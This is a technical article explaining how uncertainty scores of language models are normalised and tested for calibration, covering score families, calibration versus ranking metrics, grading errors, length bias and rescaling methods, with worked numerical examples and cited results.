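# Normalising the uncertainty scores of language models across tasks, and testing whether the resulting confidence values are calibrated

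## What a raw uncertainty score measures and why it is not a probability of being right

Uncertainty quantification for language models means giving each answer a number that indicates how reliable the answer is. A system can use this number to withhold a doubtful answer and pass the question to a person, or it can show the number to the reader. An uncertainty score can have any range and should be higher for less reliable answers. A confidence value lies between 0 and 1 and should be higher for more reliable answers.

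Researchers have proposed dozens of uncertainty scores, on scales that have little in common. Normalisation means rescaling them to a common range, usually 0 to 1. To be calibrated, the rescaled scores must also match how often answers are correct, so that 80% of all answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Normalised scores can easily fail this test, but a reader who sees "0.8" next to an answer may well assume that it has an 80% chance of being correct.

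### Scores from a single answer

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything written so far. The software then picks one token, either the most probable or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The probability of a whole answer $y$ of $L$ tokens to a question $x$ is the product of the steps:

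$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

If an answer has four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, their product, $P(y \mid x)$, is 0.324. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this product as the standard confidence score for generated text, the counterpart of the probability that a classifier gives to its chosen class. Subtracting it from 1 gives the simplest uncertainty score, 0.676. The negative log-likelihood, $-\ln P(y \mid x)$, carries the same information on another scale and is 1.13 in this example. It is 0 for an answer that the model was certain to produce and grows without limit as the answer becomes less probable.

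Each further token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1, so long answers tend to get low probabilities whatever their quality. Perplexity counters this by averaging over the tokens:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{L} \ln P(y \mid x)\right)$$

The four-token answer has a perplexity of 1.33, and the lowest possible value is 1. The inverse of perplexity is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, here 0.75. So the same answer has a "probability" of 0.32 or 0.75, depending on whether we average over its length, and both numbers lie between 0 and 1.

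Token entropy also takes into account the tokens the model did not choose. At each step it is $-\sum p \ln p$ over the whole vocabulary, and the usual score is the mean over the steps. The score is 0 if one token has all the probability at every step. Its maximum is the natural logarithm of the vocabulary size, so it differs between models with different vocabulary sizes. The maximum is about 10.4 for 32,000 tokens and 11.8 for 128,000.

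### Scores from several sampled answers

Another family of scores rests on repetition. One puts the same question to the model $K$ times, with random sampling, and measures how far the answers disagree. A plain count of different strings would overstate the disagreement, since "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" are the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, therefore groups the answers by meaning first. A separate model judges whether each of two answers implies the other, and answers that do go into one cluster. With clusters $C_1, \dots, C_M$, and $\hat{P}_m$ for the summed probability of the answers in cluster $m$, the score is

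$$U_{SE} = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|C_m|}{K} \ln \hat{P}_m$$

When only a model's text is available, the score can use the frequency of each meaning among sampled answers instead of its probability. If three of five answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" mean Canberra and two mean Sydney, the score is $-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.4 \ln 0.4) = 0.67$.

Graph-based scores replace hard clusters with a network in which more similar answers have stronger links. The link strengths form a table $S$ of similarities between every pair of answers, each between 0 and 1. The degree score is one minus the average similarity, or $1 - \text{trace}(D)/K^2$, where $D$ is the diagonal matrix of the row sums of $S$. The eigenvalue score is a soft count of the separate meanings. It equals $\sum_k \max(0, 1 - \lambda_k)$, where the $\lambda_k$ are the eigenvalues of $I - D^{-1/2} S D^{-1/2}$. If answers with the same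 meaning have similarity 1 and the others 0, the five samples about Australia get a degree score of 0.48 and an eigenvalue score of 2.

Scores like these describe the question more than the answer. Liu and colleagues reserve the word "uncertainty" for a quantity that depends only on the question, and "confidence" for one that also depends on the particular answer. A "Canberra" and a "Sydney" sampled from the model above both get a semantic entropy of 0.67, though only "Canberra" is right.

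### Scores from asking the model

The last approach is to ask the model about its own answer. For the score known as P(True), one shows the model its answer, asks whether it is true, and takes the probability that the next token is "True". The uncertainty score is one minus that probability. One can also prompt the model to include its confidence in the reply, as a number or as a phrase from a fixed list ("almost certain", "unlikely") that the researcher converts into a number.

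Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, compared nearly thirty scores from all these families and some others, and found that no family was best in every test. P(True) was usually no better than random at picking out bad answers from two models of 7 and 12 billion parameters. The models were perhaps too small, since earlier work had found P(True) useful with much larger ones. Stated confidence did worse than sampling-based scores on two sets of free-form questions, but better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

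### Why the ranges do not match

| Score | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − sequence probability | 0 | 1 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0 | no limit |
| Perplexity | 1 | no limit |
| Mean token entropy | 0 | log of vocabulary size |
| Semantic entropy, from probabilities | 0 | no limit |
| Semantic entropy, from frequencies | 0 | log of K |
| Eigenvalue score | 1 | K |
| Degree score | 0 | 1 − 1/K |
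| 1 − P(True) | 0 | 1 |

In the rows that contain $K$, the score depends partly on how many answers are sampled. Five answers with nothing in common get an eigenvalue score of 5, and twenty such answers get 20, although the model is equally inconsistent in both cases. The degree score stays below 1 but has the same defect in a milder form. Total disagreement gives 0.8 with five samples and 0.95 with twenty. Some scores outside the table can be negative, such as those that subtract one distance from another.

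Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Language Models*, plotted several uncertainty scores for GPT-3.5-turbo on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short answers. Semantic entropy passed 100 for some questions, while the degree score could not exceed 1. On that plot, 0.9 would be a very low semantic entropy but close to the worst possible degree score. Rescaling any of these scores to run from 0 to 1 changes its units but does not make it a probability of being right.

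### Why a number between 0 and 1 need not be a chance of being right

Sequence probability, $P(y \mid x)$, already lies between 0 and 1, but it is the probability that the model produces exactly the string $y$ given the question $x$, not the probability that the content of $y$ is true. A model can assign a high probability to a false answer or a low probability to a true one.

The probability a model gives to an answer can be far lower than the chance that the answer is right, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model puts 0.3 on each of three phrasings of the correct answer and 0.1 on a wrong one. Each correct phrasing has a probability of only 0.3, although the model would answer correctly nine times in ten. Vashurin and colleagues also point to uncertainty about which facts to mention. A model that could open a biography with the birthplace or the profession will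 split its probability between them, even though neither choice is an error.

Claim-conditioned probability is meant to remove this. At each token of a claim, it takes the most likely alternatives and uses a model that judges implication to sort them into those that keep the meaning, those that contradict it and those that do neither. It then divides the probability of the alternatives that keep the meaning by the total probability of the first two groups, and multiplies the results across the claim. The uncertainty score is one minus this product. In the benchmark of Vashurin and colleagues, it was the best-performing score on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, for one of the two models.

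Even after the effect of wording is removed, the probability a model gives an answer can also be too high. If many texts in its training data repeat a popular mistake, the model may produce that mistake nearly every time. Nearly all the samples will then agree, and the semantic entropy will be close to 0 even though the answer is wrong. Agreement among samples measures how stable the model's output is. Stability often correlates with correctness, which is why these scores are useful, but the strength of that correlation has to be measured for each model and each kind of question.

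P(True) is still the probability of a token after a particular prompt, even though that prompt asks the model whether an answer is true. A stated "90%" is likewise generated text, and Huang and colleagues warn that such figures depend heavily on the wording of the request.

The case for treating token probabilities as probabilities of being right is strongest in multiple-choice tests. The answer is a single letter, so differences in wording don't affect the score, and the model is in effect a classifier. On MMLU, plain sequence probability came first among all the scores in the benchmark for one model and second for the other. However, this result only concerns ranking. It shows that more probable letters were more often right, but not whether letters with probability 0.8 were right 80% of the time.

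### Calibration and discrimination

That leaves two separate things to ask of a score. The first is calibration. A confidence value $C$ is calibrated if, for every value $c$ that it takes,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid C = c) = c$$

For graded outcomes, such as the quality of a translation on a scale from 0 to 1, Liu and colleagues replace the probability with the average outcome: $E[\text{outcome} \mid C = c] = c$. Both definitions average over a population of questions and the model's answers to them. A score that is calibrated for one model and one source of questions may therefore not be calibrated if either changes.

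The second is discrimination, which is how well the score ranks good answers above bad ones. Only the order matters, so the score can be on any scale. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a lower uncertainty score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the score ranks answers no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. To compute AUROC, every answer must be marked right or wrong.

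The prediction rejection ratio, or PRR, also accepts graded outcomes. One discards the answers step by step, the most uncertain first, and records the average quality of those that remain. The area under the resulting curve then has to be put between two reference points, the area for a random order and the area for an ideal order, which discards the worst answers first:

$$PRR = \frac{AUC_{score} - AUC_{random}}{AUC_{ideal} - AUC_{random}}$$

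Suppose a score ranks four answers from least to most uncertain, and in that order they are right, wrong, right and wrong. The score correctly orders three of the four pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so its AUROC is 0.75. Keeping the four, three, two and one least uncertain answers gives average qualities of 0.5, 0.67, 0.5 and 1, with a mean of 0.67. The ideal order would give a mean of 0.79, and a random order 0.5. PRR divides the score's gain over random (0.17) by the ideal order's gain (0.29), which gives about 0.57. A PRR of 0 is no better than chance, and a negative PRR is worse. On summarisation, Vashurin and colleagues found that most of the scores built on token probabilities had a PRR near or below 0.

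Neither property implies the other. If a model is right on 60% of questions, a program that attaches 0.6 to every answer is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. Conversely, halving a set of calibrated confidence values keeps the answers in the same order, so AUROC and PRR don't change, but the values are no longer calibrated.

Something close to this happens with real scores. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a large comparison that includes sequence probability and perplexity on the TriviaQA questions, with two small models from Meta's Llama 3.2 family. It reports AUROC and the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, both as percentages.

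| Model | Score | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Sequence probability | 61.75 | 28.98 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Perplexity | 62.78 | 64.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Sequence probability | 59.73 | 51.76 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Perplexity | 60.61 | 37.87 |

On the 1B model, the two scores are almost equally good at ranking answers, though neither is very good, yet one has more than twice the expected calibration error (ECE) of the other. Perplexity has no upper limit and ECE requires values between 0 and 1, so Ou and colleagues must have rescaled perplexity first, but their description of the experiments does not specify how. Perplexity's ECE of 64 therefore reflects both the score itself and an unknown rescaling.

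Sequence probability is better calibrated on the 1B model but worse on the 3B model, while the AUROCs stay within a point of each other. The likely reason is that its confidence is close to 0 for nearly every answer. In that case, the ECE and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, would both be close to the share of answers that are correct. The Brier score for sequence probability is 29.02 on the 1B model and 51.76 on the 3B model, almost the same as the ECE in each case. If this explanation is right, the 1B model answered about 29% of the questions correctly and the 3B model about 52%, and sequence probability looked better on the 1B model mainly because that model was usually wrong.

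## The outcome that a confidence value predicts

Accuracy figures such as the 29% and 52% above depend on a rule for deciding which answers are correct. A confidence value predicts whether that rule will count an answer as correct. The same value for the same answer can be too high under a stricter rule or too low under a looser one.

### Binary and graded outcomes

A multiple-choice answer is correct if its letter matches the key. Free-form answers are harder to grade. They can be graded by exact match, which makes minor corrections to case and punctuation and then compares the answer with a list of reference answers. They can also be graded by a judge model, a language model that reads the question, the reference and the answer, and decides whether the answer is correct.

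Translations and summaries are rarely simply right or wrong, so researchers usually grade them. ROUGE-L measures how many words a text shares with a reference in the same order. AlignScore uses a model trained to estimate whether one text supports the facts in another, and COMET uses one trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Vashurin and colleagues use such grades directly as outcomes, so a confidence value in their benchmark predicts average quality.

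The rule for marking an answer correct varies even within one kind of task. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) lists the rules used in 14 studies of uncertainty scores, most of them on question answering. Five studies used a ROUGE score, five used a judge model, and only two used human marking.

A confidence of 0.8 means different things for binary and graded outcomes. Suppose a system gives 0.8 to ten translations, each of which has a quality of exactly 0.8. It also gives 0.8 to ten trivia answers, eight of which are right. The confidence values are perfectly calibrated in both cases, because the average outcome is 0.8. But all the translations are fairly good, while two of the trivia answers are wrong and the reader can't tell which.

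The Brier score is 0 for the translations, since every outcome equals its prediction. For the trivia answers it is $0.8 \times 0.2^2 + 0.2 \times 0.8^2 = 0.16$, the lowest score that any single confidence value could give for those ten answers. Brier scores will therefore often look better for graded outcomes than for binary ones, even if the confidence values are no more informative.

### The cut-off between right and wrong

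To compute measures such as AUROC, researchers often convert grades into right or wrong by choosing a cut-off. The cut-off affects what the confidence value should be. Take five answers with the same uncertainty score and grades of 1.0, 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1. With a cut-off of 0.3, four of them are correct, so the calibrated confidence is 0.8. Raising the cut-off to 0.5 leaves three correct and lowers the calibrated confidence to 0.6, and raising it to 0.8 leaves two correct and lowers it to 0.4.

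There is no agreed cut-off. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists the cut-offs used in earlier work. For ROUGE-L the usual choice was 0.5, but some studies tried values from 0.1 to 1. The usual choice was 0.3 for another word-overlap score and 0.9 for a measure of similarity in meaning.

For some grades, no cut-off separates correct answers from wrong ones well. The usual form of ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in order. It divides the length of this sequence by the length of the answer (precision) and by the length of the reference (recall), then takes the harmonic mean of the two. If the reference is "Canberra", the correct answer "The capital of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/6 and a recall of 1, which gives 0.29. A cut-off of 0.5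 would reject it. If the reference is "The capital of Australia is Canberra", the wrong answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" shares five of its six words and passes with 0.83.

The choice of cut-off can change which uncertainty score looks best. In 2024, Huang and colleagues used ROUGE-L to grade answers to 11,322 TriviaQA questions from GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that is now long outdated, and calculated AUROC at a range of cut-offs. Negative log-likelihood looked worse than the other scores, including semantic entropy, at cut-offs below 0.2, but looked best at cut-offs above 0.8, possibly because only answers that nearly repeat a short reference pass a high cut-off, and negative log-likelihood tends to be lower for short answers. Huang and colleagues proposed rank-calibration partly because it needs no cut-off.

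TriviaQA is a fairly easy case because most of its grades lie near 0 or 1. Huang and colleagues found many more grades in between on Meadow, a set of open-ended questions, so moving the cut-off there changes more of the marks.

The choice of marking rule and cut-off can also make a method look better. Ielanskyi and colleagues searched for the combination that most favoured each uncertainty score. Perplexity was among the top three scores 12.5% of the time under their reference marking, which averaged over several judge models, and 44.4% of the time under the marking that favoured it most.

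### How marking errors distort calibration

A marker can also simply make mistakes. Among answers with a given confidence, let $p$ be the share that are truly correct. Let $a$ be the share of correct answers that the marker rejects, and $b$ the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The accuracy that a researcher observes is

$$p_{\text{observed}} = p(1-a) + (1-p)b$$

If a judge rejects 10% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, a perfectly calibrated confidence of 0.9 will have an observed accuracy of 0.81 and look overconfident by nine points. The false gap is five points at a confidence of 0.5 and only one point at 0.1, so strict marking affects high confidence values most. If the judge also accepts 10% of wrong answers, the observed accuracy is 0.82 at a confidence of 0.9, still 0.5 at 0.5, and 0.18 at 0.1.

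Real error rates can be much higher. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, compared automatic markers' judgements of 384 short answers with those of people who looked up the facts. The table gives the error rates of five markers. Its last two columns apply the formula above, assuming that these errors are equally common at every level of confidence.

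| Marker | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | A true 0.9 looks like | A true 0.5 looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82% | 1% | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Reference appears in the answer | 28% | 6% | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| BEM, a model trained to compare answers | 15% | 40% | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Judge model, right or wrong | 20% | 3% | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| FactForm | 8% | 7% | 0.83 | 0.50 |

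For markers that give partial credit, the percentages are the average credit wrongly withheld or given. Feng and colleagues propose FactForm, a marker that accepts answers that match the reference and otherwise relies mainly on a note drawn from Wikipedia. Error rates also vary between sets of answers. In a pilot by the same researchers, exact match marked 48 of 115 correct answers (42%) as wrong and none of the 26 wrong answers as correct.

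The pilot tested whether such errors could lead someone to choose the wrong confidence values. Two language models answered questions from three datasets and stated how likely each answer was to be correct. Feng and colleagues used exact-match marks to fit calibration maps, which turn a score into an expected outcome. For each model and dataset, they then kept the option with the lowest Brier score on separate questions. On 141 held-out answers, the chosen options scored 0.239 better than the raw stated confidence when judged by exact match, but 0.103 worse when judged by human marks. If a system accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, switching to the chosen options would have made it reject 57.4 more correct answers per hundred, but only 7.8 more wrong ones.

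The reversal follows from the arithmetic of the Brier score. Suppose two methods give an answer confidences $c_1$ and $c_2$, its true outcome is $y$ and the marker records $m$. The marking error shifts the difference between their squared errors by

$$-2(c_1 - c_2)(m - y)$$

In one case from the pilot, a calibration map lowered the confidence in a correct answer from 1.00 to 0.72. If the answer is marked correct, the squared error is 0.08 for the map and 0 for the raw confidence. Exact match marked it wrong, which makes the errors 0.52 and 1, so the map scores better. Every correct answer that is marked wrong favours the lower confidence, so these marking errors add up instead of cancelling. The usual size of this effect is unclear. On a fresh set of questions, the chosen map was only 0.017 worse than raw confidence under human marks, and the 95% interval included zero.

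Judge models reduce these errors but can still err where the references are incomplete. Feng and colleagues examined 26 answers that reference-based marking had rejected but people found to be true. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78. Ielanskyi and colleagues recommend averaging results over several judges, and found that using four judges roughly halved the random variation. But neither averaging nor a larger sample can remove a mistake that all the judges share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reports simulations in which uncorrected confidence intervals became less likely to contain the true value as the judge's bias grew.

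If the error rates are known, one can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - b}{1 - a - b}$$

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) uses such an inversion to estimate the expected calibration error from unreliable marks. The difficulty is finding $a$ and $b$, which researchers have to estimate from human marks. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that mistakes in those marks carry over into the estimates. Rates measured on one model's answers may also be wrong for another's, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) raises for comparisons between models.

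Wrong marks do lasting harm if someone uses them to produce the confidence values. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) describes classifiers whose average confidence was 6.6 points above their accuracy. After training and calibration on data with 10% random label errors, confidence was 4.6 points below accuracy. The expected calibration error only fell from 7.0% to 6.4%, because it doesn't measure the direction of the gap. This single run can't separate the effect of the wrong labels on training from their effect on calibration.

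### When marks and scores both depend on length

Random marking errors are less harmful when the aim is only to compare uncertainty scores. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) show that, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an AUROC of $A$ becomes about $A(1-2r) + r$ if a share $r$ of the marks is wrong at random. With 10% errors, an AUROC of 1 drops to 0.90 and an AUROC of 0.80 drops to 0.74. All AUROCs move towards 0.5, but the ranking of the uncertainty scores stays the same.

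Santilli and colleagues proved that this reassurance fails when marking errors and uncertainty scores depend on the same thing. Answer length is the clearest example. Suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and 40 of each are correct. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so its AUROC as an uncertainty score is 0.5. If the marker wrongly rejects half of the correct long answers, it marks 40 short and 20 long answers right, and 10 short and 30 long ones wrong. The AUROC of length then rises to 0.71. Calibration also suffers, because a calibration map fitted to these marks would give the long answers a confidence of 0.4, although 80% of them are correct.

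To see whether this happens in practice, Santilli and colleagues combined eight uncertainty methods with seven marking rules, four question-answering datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters. They asked the models for a single complete sentence, but reference answers in such datasets are often only a word or two. The ranking of the methods changed with the marking rule. Plain counts of tokens or characters, included as baselines, did well under rules based on word overlap or similarity of meaning but came last under judge models. Sequence probability also favours short answers, so it benefits from the same bias. Correcting the score for length would not change the bias in the marks.

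Santilli and colleagues also collected four human judgements on each of 450 answers. The judge model and AlignScore agreed best with these judgements, and neither method's scores clearly depended on length, so they recommend judge models where possible. But their annotators had to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, ignoring their own knowledge. Both the annotators and the judge model would therefore mark a true answer wrong if it was missing from the references. Feng and colleagues' annotators checked the facts instead, and by that standard the three judge models gave correct answers 16% to 20% less credit than they deserved. Using the same model to answer and to judge could introduce another shared bias.

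### One value for a long answer, or one for each claim

A biography may contain dozens of claims. A single confidence value for the whole text could predict the share of its claims that are true, or the chance that all of them are. If ten claims each have a calibrated confidence of 0.9, the expected share of true claims is 0.9. The chance that all ten are true is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$ if errors are independent, and could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9 if they aren't. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) combines the claims' confidence values by taking their mean or minimum. The mean predicts the share of true claims, but the minimum is only an upper limit on the chance that all are true.

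Errors in long answers are probably not independent. Amit and colleagues tested more than 50 models on tasks with only one correct output, such as multiplying matrices, where a program can mark every element without a judge. When 15% of the earlier elements were wrong, the following ones were right only about half the time. In one task, inserting errors into the earlier part of the answer made later elements less accurate.

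Giving each claim its own confidence value requires splitting the text into claims, usually with another language model, and a score that works on fragments. One can multiply the probabilities of the claim's tokens, or ask the model whether the claim is true. Vashurin and colleagues considered sampling-based scores unsuitable, since a newly sampled text may leave the claim out. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) nevertheless uses one, the share of new samples that support the claim. On biographies written by Llama-3-8B, this score had an expected calibration error of 10.0%. A version that ignored samples in which the claim didn't appear had an error of 37.4%, so a claim's absence from other samples was a useful sign that it might be false.

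The same work compares calibration on single claims with calibration on whole answers, where the outcome is the share of the answer's claims that are true. For the better method on the same biographies, the expected calibration error was 5.6% for whole answers and 10.0% for claims, and the Brier score was 3.3% for whole answers and 17.8% for claims. The work concludes that models which look well calibrated on whole answers can be poorly calibrated on claims. But part of the difference is arithmetic, because overconfidence on some claims can cancel underconfidence on others within an answer, and binary outcomes raise the Brier score even when each confidence value equals the true probability.

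Amit and colleagues found that calibration error was fairly similar for single elements and whole lines of output. Both outcomes were binary, and the researchers had rescaled the scores before measuring the error. Ranking, however, was worse for single elements. For many models, the AUROC for elements within a single answer lay between 0.45 and 0.7, so the scores were often little help in locating the errors.

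Another option is to check only the end of a long answer. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) did this for 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, with average lengths of 286 to 2,403 tokens depending on the dataset. The team graded the final number, or the verdict on a proposed answer option, and left out scores for separate claims because they needed one value per response. A calibrated confidence of 0.8 then means that the conclusion is right four times in five, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

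## Rescaling that uses the scores alone

*LM-Polygraph* (2023) introduced a software library of uncertainty scores. In one of its examples, a model with 3 billion parameters answers the question "Who is George Bush?" with "President of the United States", and the library returns an uncertainty of −6.858. That number means little on its own, but comparing it with the scores of a few hundred other answers would at least show whether it is high or low for this model.

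The simplest normalisation methods rely on such comparisons and need no outcomes, which makes them cheap.

### Linear, quantile and standardised scaling

Linear scaling, or min-max scaling, takes the lowest and highest scores in a calibration set, $u_{\min}$ and $u_{\max}$, and places a new score $u$ between them:

$$c_{\text{lin}}(u) = \frac{u_{\max} - u}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

The subtraction turns low uncertainty into high confidence. If a new score falls outside the range of the calibration set, clipping sets the result to 0 or 1.

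Suppose ten calibration answers have the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.1, 1.6, 2.0, 2.8, 4.0 and 9.0. A new answer with a score of 1.0 gets a confidence of $(9.0 - 1.0)/(9.0 - 0.2) = 0.91$. If the highest score had been 5.0, the new answer would get 0.83, so a single unrelated answer can change the confidence by eight points. Adding an eleventh answer with a score of 100 to the original ten would raise the new answer's confidence to 0.99, and Huang and colleagues found semantic entropies above 100. When scores have no upper limit, the maximum tends to grow with the size of the calibration set, which pushes most confidence values towards 1. Using the 5th and 95th percentiles as the ends of the range limits this problem, but then about one answer in ten gets exactly 0 or 1.

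Quantile scaling uses only the order of the scores. The confidence is the share of the $N$ calibration answers that were more uncertain than the new one:

$$c_{\text{quant}}(u) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[u_i \le u]$$

Four of the ten scores are no higher than 1.0, so the new answer gets 0.60. Changing the outlier has no effect. But the method discards the distances between scores. For example, scores of 4.1 and 8.9 both get 0.10, because no calibration score lies between them. LM-Polygraph's *Normalization Methods*, a page of the library's documentation, mentions this loss of detail. It also describes the resulting values as uniformly distributed, which means that about a tenth of answers get a confidence above 0.9 and about a tenth get one below 0.1, however good or bad the model is.

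Standardising expresses a score as its distance from the mean $\bar{u}$ in units of the standard deviation $s$:

$$z = \frac{u - \bar{u}}{s}$$

The ten scores have a mean of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 2.51, so the new answer has $z = -0.50$, meaning that its uncertainty is half a standard deviation below average. Computing $z$ is useful for putting several scores on a similar scale before averaging them, but $z$ has no fixed limits, so a second step must map it to the range from 0 to 1. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{z})$ gives 0.62, and the cumulative normal distribution gives 0.69. The scores alone provide no basis for choosing between them. Skewed scores are a further problem, because with the logistic function even an uncertainty of 0, the lowest possible value of many scores, would get a confidence of only 0.71 here.

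The table shows how two changes affect the new answer. The last column gives the result if the ten scores are negative log-likelihoods and each is replaced with one minus the answer's probability.

| Method | Original scores | Outlier 9.0 becomes 5.0 | One minus probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Quantile | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Standardised, then logistic | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.54 |

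Linear scaling gives the same answer a value of 0.91 or 0.45, depending on whether the software stores a probability or its logarithm. Quantile scaling isn't affected, because taking a logarithm doesn't change the order of the scores.

### Correcting for length

Perplexity corrects for the bias of sequence probability against long answers by dividing by the number of tokens, but this can overcorrect.

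In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted straight lines to uncertainty scores as a function of answer length. When Llama 3.1 8B translated German to English, the score based on sequence probability rose with length, with a slope of 0.445 on a normalised scale. Perplexity and mean token entropy fell, with slopes of −0.076 and −0.113, which made longer translations look more reliable. Translation quality, as graded by COMET, hardly changed with length.

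Division removes the effect of length only if total uncertainty is proportional to length, and it often isn't. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the first token of a label is often much harder to predict than the rest. For example, once a model has written "Business &", the word "Finance" is almost certain to follow. Suppose the negative log-likelihood of a typical answer with $L$ tokens is $2 + 0.05L$. A typical 10-token answer then scores 2.5 and a typical 40-token answer scores 4.0, so the undivided score is biased against long answers. Dividing by length gives 0.25 and 0.10 per token, which reverses the bias.

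UNCERTAINTY-LINE subtracts the fitted line instead:

$$u'(y) = u(y) - (\alpha L + \beta)$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from a regression of scores on lengths in a calibration set. If the fitted line is $2 + 0.05L$, a 10-token answer that scores 2.0 gets −0.5, because it is less uncertain than usual for its length. A 40-token answer that scores 4.4 gets +0.4. Dividing by length would reverse the ranking, giving 0.20 and 0.11 per token.

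The researchers tested the method with three models on eight translation datasets. With COMET as the measure of quality, the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) rose by an average of 0.09 for sequence probability, 0.05 for perplexity and 0.08 for mean token entropy. PRR did not rise for a score based on word overlap between sampled answers; that score already depended little on length.

Removing the effect of length is a mistake if long answers really are worse. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, longer solutions were less often correct, presumably because harder problems take more steps. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line to quality as a function of length and use it to add that trend back to the scores. This requires marked answers, so the method no longer works from scores alone. The user also has to know in advance whether longer answers are really worse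 on the task, and the straight lines may fit poorly where the effect of length is more complicated.

*UMAS* (2026), which proposes a score for teams of language-model agents, reports a case where text length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. Switching to length-normalised probabilities lowered the AUROC of the proposed score from 0.74. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and length-normalised ones for long answers, whose raw probabilities become very small. It adds that a normalised value is no longer the probability of sampling the answer, which matters for any theory that treats it as one. The residuals from a regression aren't probabilities either, since they can be negative, and they still need one of the scalings above to reach the range from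 0 to 1.

Multiple-choice tests with options of different lengths show the same trade-off. For models that answer questions about images, *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) divided each option's log-probability by a power of the option's length. Accuracy improved when the correct option was the shorter one and fell when it was the longer one, with little or no gain on average.

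### Renormalising over the allowed options

When a model has to choose from a list of options $\mathcal{Y}$, one can divide the probability of its chosen option by the total for the list:

$$\hat{c}(y \mid x) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{\sum_{y' \in \mathcal{Y}} P(y' \mid x)}$$

In an example from *JET* (2026), two candidate answers with probabilities of 0.06 and 0.02 are rescaled to 0.75 and 0.25. These values depend on which candidates are listed. If the first candidate appeared twice, each copy would get only $0.06/0.14 = 0.43$. The number of options also matters, because the most probable of two options always gets at least 0.5, while the most probable of four can get as little as 0.25.

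*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) extends the method to open-ended questions by renormalising P(True). It allows the replies "Yes" and "No", and divides the probability of "Yes" by the sum of the two probabilities.

Renormalising can change which answers look most reliable, because it divides by the total probability of the valid answers, which differs from question to question. Suppose a model assigns 0.30 to "Yes" and 0.05 to "No" on one question, with the remaining 0.65 going to words that aren't valid answers. On another question it assigns 0.50 to "Yes" and 0.45 to "No". The raw probability of "Yes" is higher on the second question, but the renormalised probability is higher on the first (0.86 compared with 0.53).

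Xie and colleagues compared raw and renormalised probabilities for five models on seven tasks, four with fixed options and three that used the Yes/No question. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Model | Raw | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.538 | 0.748 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.654 | 0.771 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.791 | 0.792 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.755 | 0.806 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.799 | 0.810 |

The paper reports AUROC gains of up to 33.1%. The largest is 33.1 percentage points, from 0.457 to 0.788, for the smallest Gemma model on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. The raw probability was worse than chance in that case, which left a lot of room for improvement. The paper calls the improvement consistent, but AUROC fell in five of the 35 combinations of model and task, though never by more than 0.018. Renormalising seems to help a lot when raw probabilities rank answers badly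 and to make little difference otherwise.

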